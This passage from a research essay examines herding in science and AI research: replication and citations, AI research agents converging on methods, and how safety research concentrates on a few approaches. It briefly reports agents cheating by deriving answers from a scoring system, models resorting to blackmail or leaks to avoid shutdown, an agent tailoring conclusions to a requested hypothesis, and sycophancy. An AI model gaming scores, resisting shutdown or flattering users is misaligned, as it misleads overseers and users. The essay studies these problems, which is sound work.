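Greenberg chose the example and did not test whether the belief was true, so the study doesn't show how common such cases are. AI research has at least one milder case, in which several studies used the constants in the scaling formula from DeepMind's 2022 paper without checking them and spread an error that the original data could have exposed.

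### Whether failed replications change minds

Psychologists and economists have repeated large numbers of published experiments with new participants. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three of these projects, which covered leading journals in psychology and economics as well as *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

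Before the replications, experts bet on the results and predicted them fairly well. The papers they doubted also had more citations. Researchers apparently had doubts that didn't show up in the citation counts, although the people who bet may not have been the ones who cited the papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence for more interesting findings, but they could not test this.

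A 2024 blog post with the same title as the study, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, points out that the press release announced "153 times more" citations when the paper had found 153 more. Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, objected to treating a paper as false because one replication missed a statistical threshold. A reader added that surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention, so the pattern could arise without lax reviewing.

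Larger samples give a weaker result. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (2022) combined 190 studies from eight replication projects and found that citation counts did not predict which would replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that the citation gap they found is small, and not significant in the psychology project alone. So highly cited results are probably no less reliable than others, but a high citation count is poor evidence that a result is right.

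Failed replications seem to reduce citations somewhat. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication. Citations afterwards were about 14% lower than expected, and the decline grew over time, though other criticism of the same papers may have contributed. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) found that critical comments in a leading journal received few citations and didn't reduce citations to the original papers, even when they identified serious problems.

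Many published results in the social and behavioural sciences do not replicate. A project with 865 researchers reported in April 2026 that 49% of 164 papers from these fields had replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). This figure depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the project's main paper on replication, reports rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of judging success.

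### Who enters a field and what they study

If researchers defer to a leading figure, the field should change when that person is gone. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests this with 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compares each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

After a scientist's death, collaborators published less in the subfield and non-collaborators published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6% in a working-paper version of the study. Rivals already in the subfield did not take over, and the newcomers mostly came from other fields. They drew on different earlier work and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers.

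Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who had not generally kept them out by controlling grants or journals. There were signs, though, that newcomers were rarer where the remaining collaborators formed a close network or had influence over funding and publication. Their reluctance resembles reputational herding, but outsiders may also have reasonably avoided competing with someone very good at the subject.

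Researchers also tend to choose safe experiments. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated biomedical knowledge as a network of links and used millions of articles published over 30 years to infer how scientists choose which links to test. Scientists mostly stayed close to molecules that were already important. The team calculated that more risk and less repetition would speed up discovery, especially in mature fields.

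James Evans, one of the researchers, said in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) that more risk-taking would require changing how scientists are rewarded, for example by judging a whole group's results, as Bell Labs once did. Daniele Fanelli, a Stanford researcher who was not involved, told Inside Science that the study was impressive but observational. It could not establish whether incentives made scientists cautious or whether caution was a rational choice.

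The advice to repeat less is also hard to reconcile with Danchev and colleagues' finding that claims supported by several independent papers are more reliable. A field needs some people to look for new links and others to check those already reported.

Convergence may get worse as a field grows. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When a field published more papers in a year, the best-known papers took a larger share of the citations, the list of top papers changed less, and new work was less likely to displace old work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who cannot keep up fall back on work that everybody already knows. But people often cite a famous paper out of habit, so a stable list of citations doesn't prove that the research has stopped changing.

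Evans worked on three of these studies, and Rzhetsky on two. By Danchev and colleagues' own argument, the three studies deserve a little less weight than three by unconnected researchers.

### AI's own record

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) sorted 110,000 preprints by topic and found that the variety of topics had stagnated or even declined in the years before the study. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than university papers, mainly because a few large technology companies published a great deal on deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. Smaller universities and research groups helped keep academic work varied.

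Klinger and colleagues worried about lock-in, in which an early lead attracts money and skills until better alternatives can't catch up. In one of their examples, early military demand favoured a nuclear reactor design that was less suitable for civilian power. Deep learning has produced models that solve open research problems, so it doesn't look like an inferior design today, but its success doesn't show what other approaches could have done with the same money. The study also measured topics in public papers, whereas frontier laboratories keep much of their work private.

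Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, provides a newer but cruder measurement, a count of titles that mention large language models at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The count was 1 in 2022, 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. These are not shares of all papers, and two papers on language models may take opposite approaches. But the rise from 2 to 264 in two years is too fast for the conference's growth to explain.

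Senator compares the present boom with the expert systems boom of the 1980s. Expert systems applied rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing diseases or configuring computers. By 1985 companies were investing roughly $1 billion a year, and manufacturers built special machines to run the software. But the programs were unreliable on anything their rules didn't cover, couldn't learn, and were expensive to maintain. When expectations collapsed, both commercial investment and funding for AI research fell. Rule-based methods survived as parts of ordinary software, such as database systems.

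Both booms involved great excitement about one technique and a need for special hardware. The differences matter at least as much. Companies invested over $252 billion in AI in 2024, and some of the world's richest firms now make the hardware. Senator describes three ways a boom can end: in disillusionment, as with expert systems; in a realistic view of what the technology can do; or in an "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations. What models achieved later in 2026 makes disillusionment unlikely for language models as a whole, but particular methods within the boom could still end that way.

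An older episode in Senator's history comes closer to herding on a single result. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the perceptron, an early neural network, could not compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Researchers then largely abandoned the approach. The proof was correct, but a network with an extra layer can compute that function, so the result was a weaker reason to give up on neural networks in general than on the perceptron.

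But neural networks might have achieved little on the computers of the 1970s, no matter how many people had worked on them. Klinger and colleagues quote a journalist's account in which backpropagation, the method that now trains these networks, was "cool math" for decades, with no great practical use until computers got faster and the engineering improved. So most researchers may have been right to work on something else, but it would have been a serious loss if everyone had.

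### The case for concentration

The best predictor of replication in Danchev and colleagues' data was the number of papers supporting a claim. Selection may explain part of this link, since true claims are easier to confirm and negative results are harder to publish. A claim gets many supporting papers only if many people study it, and 89% of the claims in the full sample had only one. Too few people in that literature worked on the same important questions, and there was too much overlap among those who did. Several teams can work on one question without sharing authors, methods or assumptions.

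Shared tools make it easier to check results. The automated experiments that exposed weak drug claims came from one central programme, and three researchers could use its data to test tens of thousands of results. DeepMind's free collection of sparse autoencoders similarly helped outsiders show where that interpretability method fell short. But a flaw in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math in reinforcement learning research.

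Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked together before waste less time on coordination and are more likely to finish a project. They also mention the Human Genome Project, which was centralised by design. Training a frontier model is similar, and a company that divided its chips equally among ten designs might produce ten poor models.

Some ideas also need a critical mass of researchers to work. The earlier example of six teams and two approaches favoured a split because any team could succeed alone. If each approach needs four teams, dividing the six equally makes both fail.

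### What carries over to AI laboratories

AI researchers can usually check a result much faster than biologists. They don't have to recruit patients or grow cells, and many experiments run on open models with public code. Sharing data and code makes a large difference in other fields too. In the 2026 project on the social sciences, researchers who reran an analysis got at least approximately the same result for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined.

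Easy checks help only if somebody runs them and others act on the results. Researchers rarely cited the contrary data on muscle disease for about 12 years, whereas tests of random rewards revealed the problem with Qwen within months of the rush into reinforcement learning. Yet most researchers in one later survey still used Qwen, much as psychologists still cite experiments that failed to replicate.

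The largest training runs are different because outsiders can rarely afford to repeat them and usually lack the data and code. Rival companies run comparable experiments but seldom publish the results. In this respect, frontier training is more like particle physics than drug research. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams.

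Citation studies also leave out much of what matters at a company. A professor can cite a doubtful result for years without consequence, whereas a laboratory that builds a doubtful method into its flagship model may lose money and customers. Laboratories therefore have better reasons than academics to notice when a training method fails, but less reason to find out whether a method they abandoned would have worked.

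The findings probably apply best to research on interpretability and other safety topics, because much of that research comes from small teams who publish their work, know one another and may wait years to learn whether a method is useful. The odds ratios for drugs and genes don't show how much to discount an interpretability result, but overlapping authors are a reason to discount it somewhat. Two of the three outside studies that DeepMind's team cited against sparse autoencoders have overlapping authors.

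## Whether AI research agents strengthen or weaken herding

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. A team that asks a model which experiment to run, or has it analyse the results, may get the same answers as its competitors, and agreement between teams is then weaker evidence that they are right. But AI systems make it much easier to check a published result or to try several approaches at once.

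### Two advisers with one source

Suppose a research director is considering a new method that is as likely to be good as bad. Two advisers, each right 70% of the time, recommend it. If they worked independently, both would recommend a good method 49% of the time and a bad one 9% of the time, so the director can be 84% confident in it. If both asked the same AI model and passed on its answer, the second recommendation adds no information, and the director can be only 70% confident.

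Usually the director won't know which of these happened. If there is an even chance that the advisers share a source, both recommend a good method 59.5% of the time and a bad one 19.5% of the time, which gives 75%. The same calculation works for larger groups that all agree:

| Advisers who agree | All independent | Even chance of one shared source | One shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
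| 3 | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 71% | 70% |

When the director doesn't know whether the recommendations share a source, ten that agree are worth less than two. Ten independent advisers would rarely all agree, so if all ten do, there is a 97% chance that they share a source.

Sharing a source can still be worthwhile if the source is good. In the earlier example, five laboratories that relied only on their own experiments were all wrong in about one case in 400. If they all followed a model that was right 90% of the time, each would be right more often, but all five would be wrong in one case in ten.

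Each frontier laboratory can consult its own models, so the laboratories' risk of making the same mistakes depends on how much models from different companies agree. Universities and small safety groups are more likely to use the same few commercial models.

### How alike the models are

For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write short articles. For each article, a model saw the titles and abstracts of 30 papers, drawn at random from a pool of 120 on one topic in machine learning, and could cite at most ten. The researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. The tenth of the papers that the models cited most still got 23–30% of the citations, while random choice would have given them about 16%. Some models left at least 15 of the papers uncited, although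 each paper had come up about 30 times.

The models preferred similar papers, with correlations of 0.77–0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63–0.70 between models from different companies. Mixing all eleven models equally removed only 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists, and the best mixture still left more than half. Paraphrasing the abstracts hardly changed the preferences of the one model the team retested, so those preferences depended on the content. The models generally favoured papers on core methods over papers on applications.

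Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks and showed no detectable favourites. One person did 41 of the 53, which weakens the comparison. Somebody with consistent tastes would also have favoured some papers, so the near-random choices may reflect how that person approached the task more than how much experts vary. Excluding that person didn't change the result but left only 12 tasks. The agreement between models doesn't depend on the experts, and it isn't necessarily a fault, since the study didn't test whether the favoured papers were the better ones to cite.

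Models from different companies make some different mistakes. In *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged 73.1% of claims correctly when they had the data, but they tended to go wrong in different ways.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Human researchers who analyse the same data often reach different answers because they make different but reasonable choices. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether AI agents also vary. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had worked on that question with the same data.

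The results mostly count against the idea that AI makes everyone use the same method. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched 20 randomly chosen human teams in the variety of its methods and that Claude Code exceeded them. No agent's analysis was identical to a human one, but the estimates were broadly similar.

But Codex's analyses were very similar to one another. The team listed the choices behind each analysis and measured the overlap between pairs. The overlap was typically 70% between two Codex analyses and about 45% between two human analyses or two Claude Code analyses. The two agents also resembled each other (55%) more than either resembled the humans (38% for Claude Code and 45% for Codex). Both usually left out Eastern Europe, which a quarter of the human teams included.

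The agents' conclusions were less reliable than their estimates. When the researchers told Claude Code to select results that fitted the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%. A laboratory that tells its agents which answer it hopes for could therefore get confirmation of a fashionable idea from data that don't support it.

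Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, came closer to observing herding. They gave 150 Claude Code agents six questions about trading in a large American stock fund. Working alone, the agents disagreed, largely because different versions of Claude tended to use different measures. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one kind of statistic and all of the Opus agents used another. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the disagreement.

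Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used Sonnet's usual statistic switched to the one in the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao could find no analytical reason for this swap and attributed it to imitation. In trial runs where the agents weren't isolated from one another, some had found and copied other agents' work.

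### The range of ideas and topics

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents produce 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did. Ideas from different models also overlapped. Four of the five models were small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range. The measure compares the meaning of texts, so some of the gap could come from models writing in a similar style.

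Agents may add more variety in methods than in problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with human papers and found that the proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches. An agent is therefore more likely to suggest a new approach to a popular problem than to suggest a neglected one.

Studies of published papers show a narrowing too, but they don't establish how much of it AI caused. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and researchers who followed them up engaged with one another 22% less. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and got nearly five times as many citations, so each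 had a reason to use it even if the field became narrower. The narrowing seems to come from scientists applying AI to problems that already have plenty of data. However, most of the papers that used AI relied on older kinds, and the study left out computer science.

James Evans, who worked on several of the studies of convergence in other sciences, also worked on this one. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which drew on a database of 227 million works, likewise found that research using AI was concentrated on fewer topics. Such research was also more likely both to be cited and to be retracted.

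Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 papers with earlier work in their fields. The share of a paper's text that closely resembled recent papers by other people rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so language models can't have started it, but they may have sped it up.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

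Language models sometimes herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset. Each trader had a private hint about the asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models acted on their private information in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

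The models relied too much on their own hints, even when earlier trades should have outweighed them, so they were not simply better reasoners. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models ignored their hints in some cases where that was the best choice, but they still tended not to herd. The models tested are now old, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This experiment and Gao and Xiao's can be reconciled because their tasks differed. The traders had a clear private hint to rely on, while the analysts faced a question with no single right method and saw reports labelled as the best. Choosing a research direction is more like the analysts' task. The trading experiment also gave each participant a separate hint, so it did not test the main worry about shared models, which is that a team can faithfully follow its own evidence and still add nothing new if that evidence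 came from the model everyone else asked.

Another argument against AI-driven herding is that people will discount agreement if they know it comes from a shared source. In the basic cascade example, a third laboratory sees two others adopt a method and follows them, even if its own experiment went badly. Suppose it knew that both had acted on advice from the same model, which was no more reliable than its own experiment. It would then count the two adoptions as one piece of evidence, which its bad result would cancel. Its decision would depend on its own experiment, so later laboratories could learn from that decision.

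This works only if laboratories know what their rivals relied on, which companies rarely disclose. It also stops working if the model is clearly more reliable than any laboratory's private experiment, because every laboratory then has good reason to follow the model and will repeat its errors.

### When uniform advice harms discovery

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a whole research community taking advice from one AI system. A hundred teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to tackle a problem. The value of each decision depends on several others, just as a drug-screening method may be useful only with a certain kind of clinical trial. Each team has the expertise to change only some of its decisions by itself, and the AI can advise on ten of the 20.

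In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, try changing one decision, or ask the AI. The team keeps a change only if its results improve. The AI gives every team the same answer, the best-performing team's current choices on those ten decisions. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared it with communities that had no AI.

The uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. When the AI's ten decisions had little to do with the other ten, moderate use of the AI still led teams to better solutions. When the two sets depended more on each other, the advice barely helped, and heavy use made the results worse. What worked for the best team often didn't suit another team's other choices, and asking the AI used up a round in which the team could have explored.

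The AI nearly always helped at first. Teams with expertise in only five decisions kept a small benefit to the end, but communities whose teams could handle 15 often finished worse off than without it, because they settled too early on a merely good solution. A frontier laboratory is more like the teams that could handle 15, and its decisions also affect one another. In the 2020 scaling study, for instance, the choice of warmup and batch size changed which model size looked best.

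Having the AI pick at random from the top tenth of teams helped only when the two halves were nearly separate. Tailoring the advice to each team's other choices helped in a much wider range of cases and, when teams used the AI lightly, kept approaches as varied as they were without it. But the simulated AI had perfect information about each team's situation and could predict exactly what a change would do. The teams could also tell immediately whether advice had worked, which safety researchers often can't.

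### Cheaper checks and parallel searches

AI agents can also expose weak results before many people build on them. Gao and Xiao used agents to re-examine ten published studies in management, finance and economics. The agents first reproduced the original estimates, then tried other defensible ways of analysing the data. Each paper typically took about three hours and cost between $28 and $96. A comparable exercise with human analysts had taken the equivalent of 27 years of work. The effects usually kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. In five of the papers, the data contradicted an explicit claim that the result was robust.

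Agents need the original materials to reproduce published results well. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports accuracy of 93.4% for Claude Code and 62.1% for Codex on tasks that supplied data and code. In one of Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, both agents reproduced a paper's numbers perfectly when they had its code, but matched about 1% or fewer when they worked from a description of the methods.

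Agents both herded and searched widely in one documented case from safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 study how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods.

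The nine agents could read one another's findings. When they all started with the same instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. In another run, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. These agents kept exploring different approaches and scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each condition had only one team of nine, so some of the difference may be luck.

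Asking Claude for a long list of specific ideas in advance did not fix the lack of variety, because the list leaned heavily towards a few approaches. The people who set up the experiment had to supply a wider range of approaches.

The agents also tried to cheat, for example by working out the correct answers from the scoring system, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But the agents had developed their methods on models with at most 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Agents save researchers' time, but the research still needs compute.

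## How safety research is spread across approaches

Published safety research, like Claude's list of ideas, favours a few approaches. Three separate counts of safety papers found many on interpretability and training methods and almost none on several other approaches. It is harder to say how concentrated the field is, because that depends on which papers people count and how they group them.

### What the leading companies publish

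Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read the titles and abstracts, and assigned each of 80 papers to whichever of 11 approaches fitted best:

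| Approach | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgements, including on tasks that are hard to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Preventing bad behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Understanding and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 |
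| Honesty | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge or skills | 2 |
| Model organisms | Deliberately creating a deceptive or otherwise flawed model to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

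Human feedback made up 39% of the papers and interpretability 24%.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only published papers. A company may keep safety research private because the research also improves its product or because attackers could learn from it. Counts can also easily miss public work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted the same three companies' publications, and a commenter pointed out that it had overlooked a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its safety research.

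The gaps can also close quickly. By late 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* named all three companies among those working on control and listed 22 papers and posts on control from the previous year. Delaney and colleagues had not expected companies' incentives to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design to grow much. But *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events in the field up to June 2026, includes two studies of model organisms that Anthropic published in the following nine months. In one, Anthropic put 16 models under pressure and found that models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down.

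### What the large conferences accept

A 2026 survey used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. It counted 2,328 as safety research. Safety research's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) with 457. Control had nine papers and model organisms had five.

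Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers in the survey, while the next most common charitable funder appeared in ten. One dominant funder could lead researchers to converge on the same approaches, because applicants learn what it likes, but those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. The survey found links to any of the safety organisations or funders on its list in only about 600 papers, so most authors seem to come from outside the specialist safety community. The counts of 120 and 600 are lower bounds, since the search missed some acknowledgements.

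In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including the same three and others on language processing and AI ethics. They found 2,182 safety papers, of which 761 were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on alignment training. Those three topics made up 72% of the total. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk had 28 papers between them, although people often cite these dangers when they argue for safety research.

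The two conference counts share many papers, and DeepSeek models classified the papers for both, so the counts are not independent. They still differ on some topics. The survey found 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, while Silva and Oduro found 11 at more than three times as many conferences. The survey includes later papers, which may explain part of the gap, and different definitions probably explain much of the rest. When Silva and Oduro had a Google model repeat their classification on samples, its results matched 98% of the decisions about whether a paper concerned safety or ethics and 85% of the decisions about whether that concern was central enough to count.

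Conference counts omit most technical reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where a lot of safety research appears. They also depend on the definition of "safety". Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition common at frontier laboratories so that they could criticise it. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none named Black communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an analysis of 6,442 papers, found that the safety and ethics communities are largely separate, so a count of either one misses most of the other's work.

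### How many approaches that amounts to

The number of categories overstates the variety if most papers fall into a few of them. The effective number of approaches corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of papers in each approach, so four approaches of equal size give 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. For the 80 company papers, the squared counts (31² + 19² and so on) add up to 1,530, so the effective number is 80² ÷ 1,530, or 4.2.

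| Dataset | Categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers, 2022–2024 | 11 | 4.2 |
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 17 | 6.1 |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 19 | 4.9 |
| Ten conferences, with topics combined into groups | 7 | 4.1 |

The difference between the first two rows may come from how papers were categorized, so it doesn't show that companies' research is less varied than conference research. Delaney and colleagues put several methods under human feedback, including ordinary training on ratings, feedback from AI judges, and debates between models. Splitting those 31 papers into groups of 15 and 16 would raise their effective number to 6.1, the same as the survey's. Combining the survey's categories for red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which both concern attacks on models, would lower its figure from 6.1 to 5.1. The datasets also cover different years and different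 kinds of publication.

Finer categories can make the field look very diverse. Arb Research's review lists about 770 papers and posts under 74 research agendas, for an effective number of about 42. But its editors looked for work on every agenda they knew of, however small, and they say on the *Methodology* page that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that is easy to write up. The effective number is therefore most useful for tracking one dataset over time with the same categories.

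### Counting people and money

Safety staff are spread across approaches differently from papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that 620 people did technical safety work at 68 organisations. By its figures, about 100 of them, or 16%, worked at organisations that specialise in evaluations. Tests for dangerous capabilities made up only 2% of the papers in the 2026 conference survey, perhaps because evaluators often publish reports on specific models instead of conference papers.

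The staff estimate is rough. It puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic are under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 teams there with different jobs. An academic also objected in the comments that the estimate misses many safety researchers at universities.

A larger disagreement is about who counts as a safety researcher. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its behaviour. Most of them are on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. If they count as safety researchers, iterative alignment is by far the largest approach by staff, although the review lists only 18 papers and posts on it. Safety research is much smaller and more varied without them.

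*A genealogy of AI safety* found about $97 million in grants for evaluations, mostly from governments and nearly all from 2024 and 2025, but only about $1 million for interpretability. The interpretability figure excludes salaries at companies and the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire. Interpretability can lead in papers while receiving few grants because companies pay for much of the work.

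### Several programmes with one premise

Concentration is most dangerous when different research programmes can fail for the same reason. Suppose three programmes each have a 30% chance of producing a safety method that works. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7³).

Now suppose that all three rest on one premise, for example that the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer. The premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each programme has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each programme still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%. Adding more programmes that rest on the same premise can never raise that chance above 50%.

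Replacing one of the three with an independent programme that has the same 30% chance of success raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 59%. Any independent programme with more than about an 8% chance of success would be a better third choice than another that depends on the premise.

These figures assume that one success is enough. If each programme addressed a different danger and a laboratory needed all three to work, the shared premise would help. All three would succeed 10.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% if the programmes were independent.

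Counting safety papers by topic doesn't show which assumptions they share. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Papers on different topics may therefore all rely on benchmark scores to predict how a model will behave outside the laboratory.

### Sycophancy as a shared flaw

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. For example, the assistants judged the same argument or poem more favourably if the user had said they liked it. Sharma and colleagues also found that, in ratings Anthropic had collected for training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which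 answer people preferred, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts.

Sycophancy looked like a clear case of several companies using one method and developing the same flaw. People reward agreement, and models trained on their ratings learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training could make a slight bias worse. If agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, training the model for high scores will make it more agreeable.

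Researchers often repeated the claim that preference training causes sycophancy without testing it against earlier stages of training, according to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, which uses preferences between answers, developers train a model to imitate example conversations. In all nine comparisons, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic after this earlier stage as after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose much more during later reinforcement learning on checkable answers than during preference training.

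These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not apply to large commercial assistants. They also don't rule out that human ratings contribute to sycophancy indirectly, because developers often use other assistants to write example conversations, and those assistants may have learned sycophancy from such ratings.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three sets of human preferences, including one from Anthropic, and found a fairly weak bias toward agreeable answers. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the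 user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

The cause of sycophancy matters when a laboratory decides which research to fund. If ratings are responsible, better ways of collecting them should help. If models learn sycophancy mainly from example conversations, much of the work on human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, would not address the cause. Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges to train a small model. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

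Companies had published little on sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features or reward hacking. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities up to March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found about 6 company papers and 16 university papers on these topics, out of more than 5,000.

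### Why research concentrates

Herding is only one possible explanation for these patterns, because companies also have commercial reasons to favour certain approaches. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. Work on model organisms does not improve the product in this way. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of papers on human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became a standard part of building any chatbot.

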